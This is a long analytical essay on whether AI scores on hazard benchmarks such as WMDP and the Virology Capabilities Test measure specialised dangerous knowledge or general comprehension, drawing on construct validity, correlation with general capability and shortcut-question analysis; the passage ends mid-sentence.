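# Do AI scores on hazard tests measure specialised knowledge or general comprehension?

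## What does a hazard-specific test ask, and what can a correct answer show?

A hazard-specific test gives a language model questions or tasks that researchers chose because they call for knowledge relevant to serious misuse, such as making biological or chemical weapons or attacking computer systems. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, outside groups and government institutes run their own, and the scores inform decisions about safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published evaluations of eight developers. Automatically marked question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, about half of OpenAI's and about 80% of Google DeepMind's.

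A score on a hazard-specific test is the number of correct answers, but readers usually want to know how much dangerous knowledge the model holds. Estimating that from the score requires an assumption about how the model arrived at its answers, because a model can get a technical question right without having learned the material behind it. How worrying a high score is depends on how often that happens.

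### How experts built the WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a widely used public hazard benchmark, a fixed test on which people compare models. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) criticised developers for keeping earlier hazard tests private, so that nobody else could study them, and for covering only a few narrow scenarios in each. They wanted a broad test that anyone could download, but publishing a test of weapons knowledge with its answer key would itself spread that knowledge.

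WMDP asks about material close to hazardous information rather than the hazardous information itself, which is why its name contains the word "proxy". It sorts knowledge into three levels: ordinary science and computing that any model should keep, truly hazardous information that no public test should contain, and a layer in between, from which it draws its questions. Each question covers a precursor to the hazardous information (something a person would have to learn earlier), a neighbour (something on the same topic but safer), or a component (one part of a larger whole). A bakery could use the same method to test whether a rival had its secret recipe for a festive loaf, without printing the recipe. It could ask how to keep a sourdough starter alive (precursor), how to make a similar loaf that every bakery sells (neighbour), and how to make the glaze (component).

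Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, which describe step by step how someone might misuse a language model in each field, and then wrote questions that such a person might encounter. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. To keep sensitive items out, the project dropped any question that an expert flagged. In biology and chemistry, which raised the most concern, two more experts judged each question separately. Lawyers then reviewed the whole set against American export controls. The work cost more than $200,000. The version that Li and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2024 has 3,668 questions with four options each. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, 408 concern chemistry, and 1,987, more than half, concern cyber security.

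The layer in between includes some questions close to what a good student would have learned anyway. In an earlier version of the test, which had 4,157 questions, its makers, Li and colleagues, classified 130 of the 412 chemistry questions as "general knowledge" and 295 of the 2,225 cyber questions as "background knowledge".

Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions from WMDP as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private set. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning (a procedure that alters a trained model so that it no longer answers from knowledge of a chosen subject). Li and colleagues took this as a sign that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge. The result does suggest that models score similarly on the two sets, though two models make a small sample. It doesn't show why, since two sets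 of questions from the same project in the same format would also give similar scores if both mostly tested careful reading and a sound grasp of ordinary biology.

### The Virology Capabilities Test, and which tests still separate models

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many with images. The model has to work out why an experiment went wrong. The test covers methods with some potential for misuse and leaves out both general molecular biology and openly hazardous material. Ho and Berg compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz, whereas VCT's writers aimed for know-how that a web search does not turn up. The marking is also much harsher. Each question lists several statements (four to ten in the version that Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)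 covers), and a model earns credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Random guessing succeeds one time in four on WMDP, whereas guessing whether each VCT statement is correct succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

Amazon has run both tests on the same three models, and the contrast is plain in the figures from Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*:

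| Test (score in per cent) | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| VCT | 15 | 30 | 29 |

Nova 2.0 Lite scored almost twice as high as Nova 1.0 Pro on VCT, but the biology row shows no advance. Researchers call a test saturated when models' scores have bunched near the top and no longer reflect further progress. Ho and Berg already described WMDP as largely saturated in June 2025.

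Scores on the chemistry part still vary widely between models. Reflection AI ran it on 13 open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) and got scores from 58.6% to 78.2%. Some of that spread may come from the method. Reflection AI gave each model the question and the four options, and took as its answer whichever of the letters A to D the model assigned the highest probability, without letting it write anything. The same models might well score higher and closer together if they could work through the question before answering.

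VCT leaves more room for scores to improve. The first results, reported in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, were 43.8% for OpenAI's o3 and 22.1% for expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, above every expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship model. On the 107 questions of a newer edition that need no images, the best of Reflection AI's 13 models, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and experts scored 21.1%. The two editions differ, so GLM-5.2's score can't be compared directly with those of the OpenAI models. Developers still use the older, easier test alongside VCT, and xAI lists both in its model card for Grok 4.6.

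Working virologists get four in five of these questions wrong, partly because of the answer key. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that each key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at finding that consensus than it had expected, while leading models are surprisingly good at it. A correct answer on VCT therefore shows that a model agrees with a small panel of specialists about a described problem. This is evidence of competence, but it does not show whether the model learned bits of practical laboratory knowledge from its training text or reasoned its way to what a sensible specialist would recommend.

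### Four ways to get the same question right

An invented question about bread makes the difficulty concrete.

> A baker's plain white dough doubles in size in an hour. She makes a second batch with the same flour, yeast and amount of water, keeps it at the same temperature, and adds sugar equal to a quarter of the flour's weight. After an hour, this dough has barely risen. What is the most likely cause?
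>
> A. The yeast was dead.
>
> B. The dough was too cold.
>
> C. The dissolved sugar drew water out of the yeast cells and slowed their fermentation.
>
> D. The flour was too weak.

The answer is C. A trained baker reaches it by *recall of a specialised fact*, without having to work anything out. She already knows that very sweet doughs rise slowly with ordinary yeast and that suppliers sell a different strain for them.

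Someone who has never baked can work out the answer by *inference from ordinary science*, without any knowledge specific to baking. Yeast consists of living cells, and sugar dissolves in the water of the dough. Water passes through a cell's membrane towards the more concentrated solution (osmosis, which most people learn about at school by salting a slice of cucumber), so the yeast cells lose water and work slowly.

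A correct answer could also come from *cues in the options*. C is much longer than the others and is the only one that gives a mechanism. Test writers tend to word the correct option more carefully, because it has to withstand challenge, and to leave the wrong ones short and undetailed. A test-taker who had noticed this habit could choose C without reading the question.

*Information in the question* can also lead to the correct answer. The two batches have the same yeast, temperature and flour, which rules out A, B and D respectively and leaves sugar as the only difference. A careful reader who had never heard of yeast could answer correctly by elimination.

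All four routes lead to the letter C, and the marker records only the letter. A better editor could close some of them. Giving the wrong options mechanisms of their own would remove the cue, and cutting the list of things the two batches have in common would prevent elimination. The editor could also rule out inference by asking at what percentage of sugar a baker should change to the other strain. A test-taker can work out the direction of the effect from osmosis but not the number, so they would have to have learned it or guess it correctly. However, that version tests whether someone has memorised a figure, and a person can know the figure without being able to rescue a dough.

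Luck is easy to correct for. Suppose a model can settle a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. On a four-option test its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. The 82% that two of Amazon's models scored on WMDP's biology questions gives *k* = 0.76. But *k* includes every question the model settled by any of the four routes, so the correction removes only luck. The formula also overstates *k* if the model can rule out some options before guessing. A model that could never identify the right option but could always rule out two wrong ones would have an expected score of 50%, which the formula would convert to a *k* of one third.

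### Specialised knowledge, general comprehension and general ability

*Specialised knowledge* means the facts and procedures of a narrow field that nobody could work out from a general education and the question alone. The sugar percentage at which bakers change yeast is an example, whereas someone who understands osmosis can work out that sweet dough rises slowly. How much counts as specialised therefore depends on how well the test-taker reasons. A strong model may need only three easy steps from school science to reach a fact that a weak model can only have memorised, so a question that tested specialised knowledge in 2024 may no longer do so.

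*General comprehension* is the ability to understand a technical text or question and draw inferences from it, whatever its subject. It carries the osmosis argument, and it carries the elimination too. (Picking the longest option takes neither comprehension nor knowledge of the subject, only familiarity with tests.)

*General ability* is what a model's scores on many unrelated tests have in common. Researchers usually summarise it as one statistic, which does not show what produces the scores. A model that has read more widely will do better in law, chemistry and history, and this raises its general ability just as better reasoning would. So if hazard scores closely follow general ability, that does not establish that models reason their way to the answers. The models that score higher may simply know more about every subject, including hazardous ones.

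### Construct validity and discriminant validity

Psychologists who design tests for people have long faced this problem and have terms for it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. An arithmetic test made of long word problems has poor construct validity for children still learning the language of the test, since a low mark may reflect their reading. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a test measures something different from what other tests measure. If every apprentice's rank in the baking exam matched her rank in a school-science exam, the baking exam would have almost no discriminant validity, and the college could cancel it without losing any information about how the apprentices rank.

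WMDP is supposed to measure hazardous knowledge. A close match between its scores and scores on tests of general science and reasoning would count against its discriminant validity. The match would not show whether models answered WMDP questions using specialised knowledge or general comprehension, because training a larger model on more text may improve both its chemistry and its reasoning. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one thing, such as removing part of the question or part of the training text, and measure how the score changes.

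Construct validity also limits what a developer can conclude from a middling score. Reflection AI reports that its model Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Based on this score and an outside assessment, it concludes that Beam's chemical knowledge stays at the level of general, publicly available science. The WMDP score gives little support to that conclusion. The benchmark's makers removed the sensitive questions, so a model with knowledge above that level could not have shown it. Reflection AI is more careful about the opposite inference, and warns that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate a working capability for chemical weapons.

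### Why the route matters

If hazard scores depend on specialised knowledge, removing the specialised material should lower them. A developer can do this by data filtering, which means leaving documents on the subject out of the training text, or by unlearning after training, the purpose for which Li and colleagues designed WMDP. If it works, the model is good at biology but ignorant of one narrow, dangerous part of it.

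If the scores instead rest on general ability, any sufficiently strong model will score well, whichever documents its developer left out, and a rising score mostly reflects general progress that other tests had already shown. Removing the specialised material would do little to reduce what the test measures. Protection would have to rely on other measures, such as giving only approved users access to the unrestricted model and screening orders for synthetic DNA, both of which Li and colleagues recommend alongside unlearning.

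A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that tries to answer WMDP's questions and does badly has neither the facts nor the means to work them out, so Li and colleagues say that it probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They do not conclude that a model that does well could help, because it may still be unable to put separate pieces of knowledge together in the right order. Ho and Berg likewise consider poor performance on biological benchmarks in general reassuring, but good performance highly ambiguous.

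The two explanations can both be true, and for most questions they probably are, because inference needs facts to work on. The non-baker's argument about the dough used no knowledge of baking, but it did rely on osmosis and on the fact that yeast is alive. Without those facts, even an excellent reasoner could only compare the two batches. Similarly, a baker who has memorised the rule about sweet doughs without understanding it will be lost when the question replaces the sugar with a large dose of salt, which also draws water out of the cells. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each contributes on a given test for a given model. If every baking book were removed from the training text, a weak model might well fail the question about the sweet dough while a strong one worked out the answer from school biology. Neither could work out the percentage at which bakers change their yeast.

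## How closely do hazard scores follow general ability?

A model's scores on tests unrelated to weapons predict its WMDP score rather well. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), who include several of WMDP's makers, measured this relationship in *Safetywashing*, as part of a wider study of whether tests that developers advertise as measures of safety measure anything besides a model's general capability. If a safety score rises whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can present ordinary progress as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to. The study's method works for any test, including hazard tests.

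### Reducing twelve tests to one score

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores that had one row for each model and one column for each ordinary test. The table for chat models covered 26 models and 12 tests, including GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), HellaSwag (common-sense inference), MMLU (a quiz across many academic subjects) and MedQA (questions from medical board exams). They then subtracted each column's average and divided by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average on that test.

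Principal component analysis then finds a weight for each column. Of all possible sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, it picks the set for which the models' weighted totals spread out most. (Without the limit on the squares, larger weights would always win.) That weighted total is the first principal component, and it serves as the model's capabilities score:

*G* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

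Here *z*₁ is the model's standardised score on the first test and *w*₁ is that test's weight. If the table had only two columns and the two tests correlated at 0.8, the weights would be equal and the component would account for (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of the variation in the table. With two unrelated tests, it would account for 50%. The percentage therefore measures how closely the tests rise and fall together. For the 12 tests and 26 chat models, it was 70.8%. Ren and colleagues list capabilities scores for eight models, ranging from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

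The last step brings in the safety or hazard test. Ren and colleagues rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by the other test, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the gap between a model's two ranks. Five models that come in the same order on both tests, except that the third and fourth change places, have Σ*d*² = 2 and ρ = 0.90. Only the order counts, so it doesn't matter if one test is much harder than the other.

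### WMDP against the general score in 2024

Ren and colleagues recoded every test so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correct answer on WMDP lowers the score, so the reported correlations with general ability are negative, at −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cyber security. The correlations for plain accuracy are the same size but positive. The researchers made the same comparison with training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

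| WMDP accuracy in | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cyber security | 0.860 | 0.857 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. The 12 ordinary tests used to build the capabilities score provide a more informative comparison. If the first component accounts for 70.8% of the variation in those tests, a typical one correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. WMDP was not used to build the capabilities score, yet it follows that score about as closely as those tests do, so it ranks models much as another general test would.

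Ren and colleagues drew a different conclusion. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlated with the capabilities score at 0.777, and they dismissed it as redundant with general capability. WMDP's correlations were negative and larger in size, and from these they concluded that more capable models have more potential for weaponisation. They also judged that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing. This judgement is right for their purpose, since no developer can use WMDP to pass off a bigger model as a safer one. For discriminant validity, though, the size of the correlation matters and its sign does not, so WMDP is at least as redundant as GPQA. The claim about weaponisation also assumes that WMDP scores reflect hazardous knowledge in particular, which the correlation can't establish.

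These figures are out of date. The strongest models in the published list, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are from early 2024, and leading models' scores on WMDP's biology questions have since clustered near the top of the scale.

### Whether one general score still describes models

A single capabilities score makes sense only if scores on ordinary tests remain correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examined this using 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score, because developers rarely run old tests on new models or new tests on old ones. For the 19 models with results on all five core tests (general knowledge, two kinds of mathematics, programming and graduate science), the first component explained 90% of the variation. The first component usually explains 40–60% in batteries of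 mental tests for people.

Krakauer then looked at shorter periods, using four of the tests. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The last group includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the decline as general ability splitting into separate skills, with skill at long chains of reasoning becoming less closely correlated with breadth of recall.

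Four models is a very small sample, however. Four points span at most three dimensions, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variation, whatever the data. Krakauer himself says that so small a sample can't confirm a second factor. None of the tests in these batteries is a hazard test, so the analysis concerns the measure of general ability rather than WMDP. It gives a reason not to assume that the 2024 correlations hold for current models, since what counts as "general ability" depends on which models are included.

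### WMDP among 56 benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including WMDP. The models range from one with half a billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is said to measure, then asked whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models alike and whether they agree more with each other than with benchmarks of other concepts.

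Desai and colleagues put WMDP under "unsafe behaviour", together with two tests of inclination, one for flattering the user's opinions and one for attitudes that would be worrying in an advanced AI. The three benchmarks' rankings of models resembled those of ordinary capability tests more than they resembled one another. This finding agrees with that of Ren and colleagues and rests on newer models, but it is an average over a mixed group of benchmarks. Desai and colleagues show WMDP's own correlations only in a chart, so there is no printed figure to compare with 0.875.

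Their WMDP scores are also flawed for this purpose because they count refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 sampled WMDP questions, so it could score no more than 33.4%, whatever it knew. Although it is one of the strongest models in the sample, it ranked below far weaker ones that answered everything. Where refusals are common, a hazard score partly measures willingness to answer, so its correlation with general ability will be too low.

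Desai and colleagues found that, among the ordinary tests, benchmarks labelled "knowledge" and benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed with each other about as well as benchmarks within either group did. Because the two kinds of test rank models in the same way, a researcher can't tell whether WMDP measures knowledge or comprehension by checking which kind its scores match more closely.

Desai and colleagues did make such a check for BBQ, a test of social bias that developers often report. They found that BBQ accuracy followed scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. This correlation was a useful warning, and the reason for it is clear from BBQ's questions. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model that reads carefully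 will give that answer whether or not it holds a stereotype.

Tests can also agree because they share a format. Desai and colleagues compared the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Most of this effect came from the difference between tests marked by an AI judge and all other tests. Multiple-choice tests and tests with short exact answers were hard to tell apart. The comparison did not include WMDP, but if the same pattern holds for it, its multiple-choice format explains only a small part of its agreement with general tests, some of which ask for written answers.

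### Subtracting general ability

Two hazard tests may agree because both draw on specialised knowledge, or only because both follow general ability. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left once general ability is out of the picture. For hazard tests A and B and a general score G, it is

*r*(A,B | G) = (*r*(A,B) − *r*(A,G) × *r*(B,G)) / √((1 − *r*(A,G)²)(1 − *r*(B,G)²))

The product in the numerator is the correlation that A and B would have if they shared nothing but G. The denominator rescales the remainder to the variation that G leaves unexplained. Suppose the two hazard tests correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.90 each with general ability. The numerator is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04 and the denominator is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which gives 0.21. Either test therefore accounts for 72% of the total variation in the other (0.85²), but about 4% of the variation that G leaves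 unexplained (0.21²).

Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, did this kind of subtraction on a harmless subject. They compared 51 models on 12 tests of spatial and robotic skill, such as pointing to an object in a picture, and measured general ability with nine other tests of vision and language. The average correlation between pairs of the spatial tests was 0.487, and it fell to 0.250 with general ability removed. About half of the agreement between tests of a supposedly special skill therefore came from general ability.

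It matters that their general score came from outside the set. Krakauer built his first component from five tests and then removed it from the same five. The ten correlations between the remainders averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He takes this as a sign of trade-offs between specialised skills that general ability had hidden. Most of that negative average, though, follows from the method. His five tests have nearly equal weights, so each model's five remainders add up to almost zero, and five quantities that always sum to zero and vary equally must correlate at −0.25 on average. The departures from that average are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still correlated at +0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at +0.53, so some structure remains after the general score is removed. The general score used to analyse a hazard test should therefore exclude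 hazard questions.

A partial correlation is also sensitive to small changes when the original correlations are high. If the two hazard tests in the example correlated with general ability at 0.85 instead of 0.90, their partial correlation would be 0.46 instead of 0.21. Random error in the general score matters as much, because controlling for a noisy measure removes too little of the effect of general ability. If 5% of the variation in the general score is noise, correcting for it lowers the partial correlation from 0.21 to −0.02, and there is no longer evidence that the two hazard tests share anything beyond general ability. Even a reliable partial correlation of 0.21 might not reflect hazardous knowledge. If some models refuse dangerous-sounding questions and others don't, that difference will affect scores on both hazard tests and can make them correlate.

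### From whole tests to single questions

A total score hides which questions a model got right. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question (an "item"). In its simplest form, the one-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds: 73% means odds of about 2.7 to 1, whose logarithm is 1, and 50% means even odds, whose logarithm is 0.

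Desai and colleagues used this model to ask whether two benchmarks need one ability or two. They pooled the right and wrong answers to both benchmarks, cutting the longer one to the length of the shorter, and hid 20% of the answers. They then estimated abilities and difficulties from the rest in two ways. One version gave each AI model a single ability for both benchmarks:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*)))

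The other gave it a separate ability for each, so that questions from benchmark A use the first of these equations and questions from benchmark B the second:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − *b*))) and *P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_B − *b*)))

Finally, they checked which version better predicted the hidden answers. They measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A gain near zero means that one ability predicts the answers about as well as more than one.

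If an AI model has ability 1 on ordinary questions and 0 on hazard questions, it will correctly answer 73% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the hazard questions at difficulty 0. A single ability value for both kinds of question would have to lie between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.5 would predict 62% for each. Using a separate value for each kind allows both predictions to be correct.

The gains were small almost everywhere. For two capability tests, using separate abilities improved the measure by an average of 0.012, just over one percentage point. For one capability test and one test from the "unsafe behaviour" group, the gain was 0.016. Desai and colleagues first undid the recoding, because a single ability can't represent two tests that run in opposite directions. The gain was much larger, 0.062, when one test measured whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they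 refuse harmless ones. The method can therefore detect a large difference, and it found little difference between the unsafe-behaviour group and ordinary capability. The 0.016 figure is again an average over three benchmarks, two of which don't test knowledge.

The gain is also an average over AI models, so it can be small even if one model differs greatly from the rest. If only one of the 53 had learned a great deal of biology but none of its dangerous parts, adding a second ability would improve predictions for less than 2% of the answers. The overall gain would stay close to zero, even though a regulator would want to know that this model lacked the dangerous knowledge.

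### When equally able models differ on a question

Psychologists look for such cases by testing for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when two groups of test-takers with the same ability have different chances of answering a question correctly. In a human exam, a question about a regatta may be harder for children who have never seen one than for others who are equally good at the subject. For AI models, the two groups might be models trained on certain documents and models whose developers left those documents out of the training text.

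If 40 models from the second group all have ability 1 and a hazard question has difficulty 0, the formula predicts that 73% of them will answer correctly. If only 20 do, the observed rate is 50%, or 0 logits against a predicted 1, a shortfall of one logit. The group performs on this question as if its ability were 0 instead of 1. With ten models and five correct answers, the shortfall would be the same, but a result at least that low would occur by chance about one time in ten.

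The analyst has to estimate ability from other, harmless questions. If the group falls one logit short on every question of a hazard test and the analyst estimates ability from that same test, the estimate will be 0 instead of 1. The formula will then predict 50%, which is what the group scores, and the shortfall will go undetected.

With a sound estimate of general ability, comparing results on different kinds of question can help to separate knowledge from comprehension. A model that had read nothing about baking should do worse than equally able models when asked at what percentage of sugar bakers change their yeast, but as well as them when asked why a very sweet dough rises slowly. If it trailed them equally on both questions, missing baking facts would be a poor explanation.

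A shortfall can have causes other than missing knowledge, such as refusals. A model that would answer 73% of the questions correctly but refuses two-thirds of them at random scores 24%, which is 2.1 logits too low. Some models' training data may have included the question and its answer, which would make other models look weak by comparison. Testing a model on a harmless question with the same solution steps would help rule out poor reasoning as the cause.

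The simple formula is also wrong for multiple-choice tests, because it lets a weak model's probability of success fall to zero, while blind guessing on WMDP succeeds 25% of the time. More elaborate versions add a floor to the probability. With a floor of 25%, the prediction for ability 1 and difficulty 0 rises from 73% to 80%, so the same observed 50% becomes a larger shortfall. Anyone looking for such patterns could start with the models' answers to each question, which Desai and colleagues have published.

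### Few models, and many of them relatives

Ren and colleagues calculated their correlations from 26 chat models, whereas statistics on human tests usually come from hundreds or thousands of people. If the models had been independent draws from a large population, the usual approximation would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.94 for the biology correlation of 0.875. That interval is wide, but every value in it is high. Partial correlations would be much less certain. The interval for the 0.21 in the worked example would run from about −0.20 to 0.56, and distinguishing 0.21 from zero would take nearly 90 independent models.

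Models are not independent of one another, because one developer releases the same design in several sizes, trained on much the same text, and other developers build on the result. The 53 models in Desai and colleagues' study belong to 31 families, and the Falcon 3 family alone contributes four. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly drew whole families at random and recalculated the correlations, so that models from the same family entered or left the sample together. The resulting intervals are rightly wider than if every model counted as a separate piece of evidence. The general score itself is more stable. When Krakauer left out his 19 models one at a time, the direction of the first component never changed by more than six degrees.

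### Narrow ranges and ceilings

The size of a correlation also depends on how much the models differ from one another. Ren and colleagues sampled models ranging from tiny ones to the best open ones of the day, and across a range that wide, scores on almost any two tests of skill will correlate. If the models' general scores had only 30% of the original spread and the underlying relation stayed the same, the biology correlation would drop from 0.875 to about 0.48. A low correlation among today's leading models would therefore be weak evidence that a hazard test had begun to measure something other than general ability.

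Score ceilings have a similar effect. Amazon's three Nova models scored within two percentage points of one another on WMDP's biology questions. Chance moves such a score by about one percentage point in either direction, so their order means little. A rank correlation across many such models will shrink towards zero because the ranks near the top are largely random.

Scores on the general tests also reach a ceiling. Krakauer estimates that the best MMLU scores are levelling off at about 94%. If a hard hazard test such as VCT still separates models after the general test has stopped doing so, its scores will seem to stop following general ability, although they might still have followed scores on a harder general test.

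Desai and colleagues tried to exclude benchmarks with ceiling effects by dropping any on which the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. WMDP passed this test, but the median came from a sample with many small and old models, so passing doesn't show that WMDP still separates the leading models.

### What a high correlation leaves open

Among schoolchildren of different ages, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, even though height doesn't help children understand words. Language models' reasoning and knowledge can likewise rise together without one producing the other, because developers train newer models with more compute on more text, which improves both.

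Krakauer tested one version of this explanation, release date. He fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time, with slopes from 9 points a year (MMLU) to 34 (competition mathematics), and kept only how far each model lay above or below the line. The first component then explained 77% of the variation on the five core tests, down from 90%. Release date accounts for part of the agreement, but a model that is good for its age on one test still tends to be good for its age on the others. Desai and colleagues split their models by release date, at October 2024, and eight of their nine main results held in both halves. One of those eight was that some safety benchmarks, including WMDP's group, tend to follow the capability tests.

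Model size is a stronger candidate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses appears to be a stand-in for model scale. The figures from Ren and colleagues fit this well. If compute were the only link between WMDP accuracy and the capabilities score, the correlation between them should be about the product of their separate correlations with compute. Biology accuracy correlates with compute at 0.911. The capabilities score correlates with compute at 0.965 in base models (models before the training that turns them into chat assistants), and Ren and colleagues describe the relation for chat models as similarly strong. The product is 0.88, and the observed correlation is 0.875. For chemistry the product is 0.80 against an observed 0.81, and for cyber security 0.83 against 0.86. The calculation is rough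 because it mixes two sets of models, but it leaves little of the correlation for any other link to explain.

Two tests can correlate strongly even if they measure different things. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) explains that the most widely accepted theory of human mental abilities treats reasoning and memory as separate but expects them to correlate, because both are tied to a general factor. He adds that it is far from obvious that this theory carries over to language models.

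Suppose one version of WMDP asked only for facts that a model must have memorised, and another asked only questions that a careful reader could answer from school science. Larger models trained on more text would do better on both. If scores on each version correlated with training compute at 0.95, and the capabilities score did too, each version would correlate with the capabilities score at about 0.90, even without any further connection. A correlation that high shows that scores are related to general capability, but not whether the questions test memorised facts or reasoning. To find out, researchers need to compare models that reason equally well but differ in the specialised facts they know. Developers can make such models by filtering the training data.

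## How many hazard questions can be answered without the knowledge they test?

Training a model on filtered data takes a lot of compute. A check that takes much less is to show an existing model only the answer options, without the question. On a four-option test, a model that needs the question should be right about a quarter of the time. A model that does much better is using clues in the options.

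O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran this options-only check on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. They were training models without documents on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) and wanted to be sure that any remaining score reflected knowledge rather than skill at multiple-choice tests. They tested three open-weight models from other developers. Given only the answer options, Llama 3.3 70B chose the right one 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3, the highest scorer, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported knowledge ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

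All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 31.81% of the set. O'Brien and colleagues classed these as shortcut questions and put the other 868 into a subset they call WMDP-Bio Robust.

### How much of the agreement is luck?

If three test-takers guess independently on a four-option question, the probability that all three are right is (1/4)³ = 1/64, or about 1.6%. Over 1,273 questions, this would happen about 20 times, so luck explains few of the 405.

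The three models also tended to answer the same questions correctly. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on 0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 = 14.1% of the questions, or about 179. The actual number was more than twice that, so whatever helped the models was concentrated in particular questions.

The robust subset still contains some weaker cues. Llama 3.3 was right on about 696 questions in all, which leaves 291 correct answers among the subset's 868 questions, or 33.5%. The same subtraction gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. Three blind guessers would average 23.8% on a subset chosen this way, slightly under 25% because the selection removes the questions that all three guessed correctly. Llama 3.3 evidently used some cues that the other two models missed.

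### What could a model score if it knew nothing?

Suppose a model has no biology knowledge but gets all 405 shortcut questions right from the options and guesses at random on the other 868. On average, it would answer 405 + 868/4 = 622 questions correctly, a score of 48.9%. O'Brien and colleagues found that a simpler strategy, always choosing the longest option, scores 46%.

A WMDP biology score of 50% therefore looks much less impressive against a baseline of 48.9% than against the usual 25%. Raising the baseline affects high scores less. Two of Amazon's models scored 82%, which, after correcting for guessing, becomes 0.76 with the 25% baseline and (0.82 − 0.489)/(1 − 0.489) = 0.65 with the 48.9% baseline.

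Shortcut questions and luck can give a weaker model at most 48.9%, because it may miss cues that three larger models all caught. O'Brien and colleagues' own model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on unfiltered text, got only 73.33% of the shortcut questions right, even when it could see the questions. A model that did equally well on the shortcut questions and guessed on the rest would score about 40% overall. Llama 3.3 scored 54.67%, so the upper bound does not hold for stronger models.

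### Scoring each answer separately

O'Brien and colleagues' second remedy keeps the question but stops the model from comparing the answer options. They call the result a cloze subset, after fill-in-the-gap school exercises. They first used OpenAI's o3 model to identify questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and dropped these 197 questions.

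They did not reword the other 1,076 questions. They gave the model each question four times, each time followed by a different candidate answer, and calculated how probable the model found that answer. For an answer made up of *L* tokens (words or pieces of words), the score is

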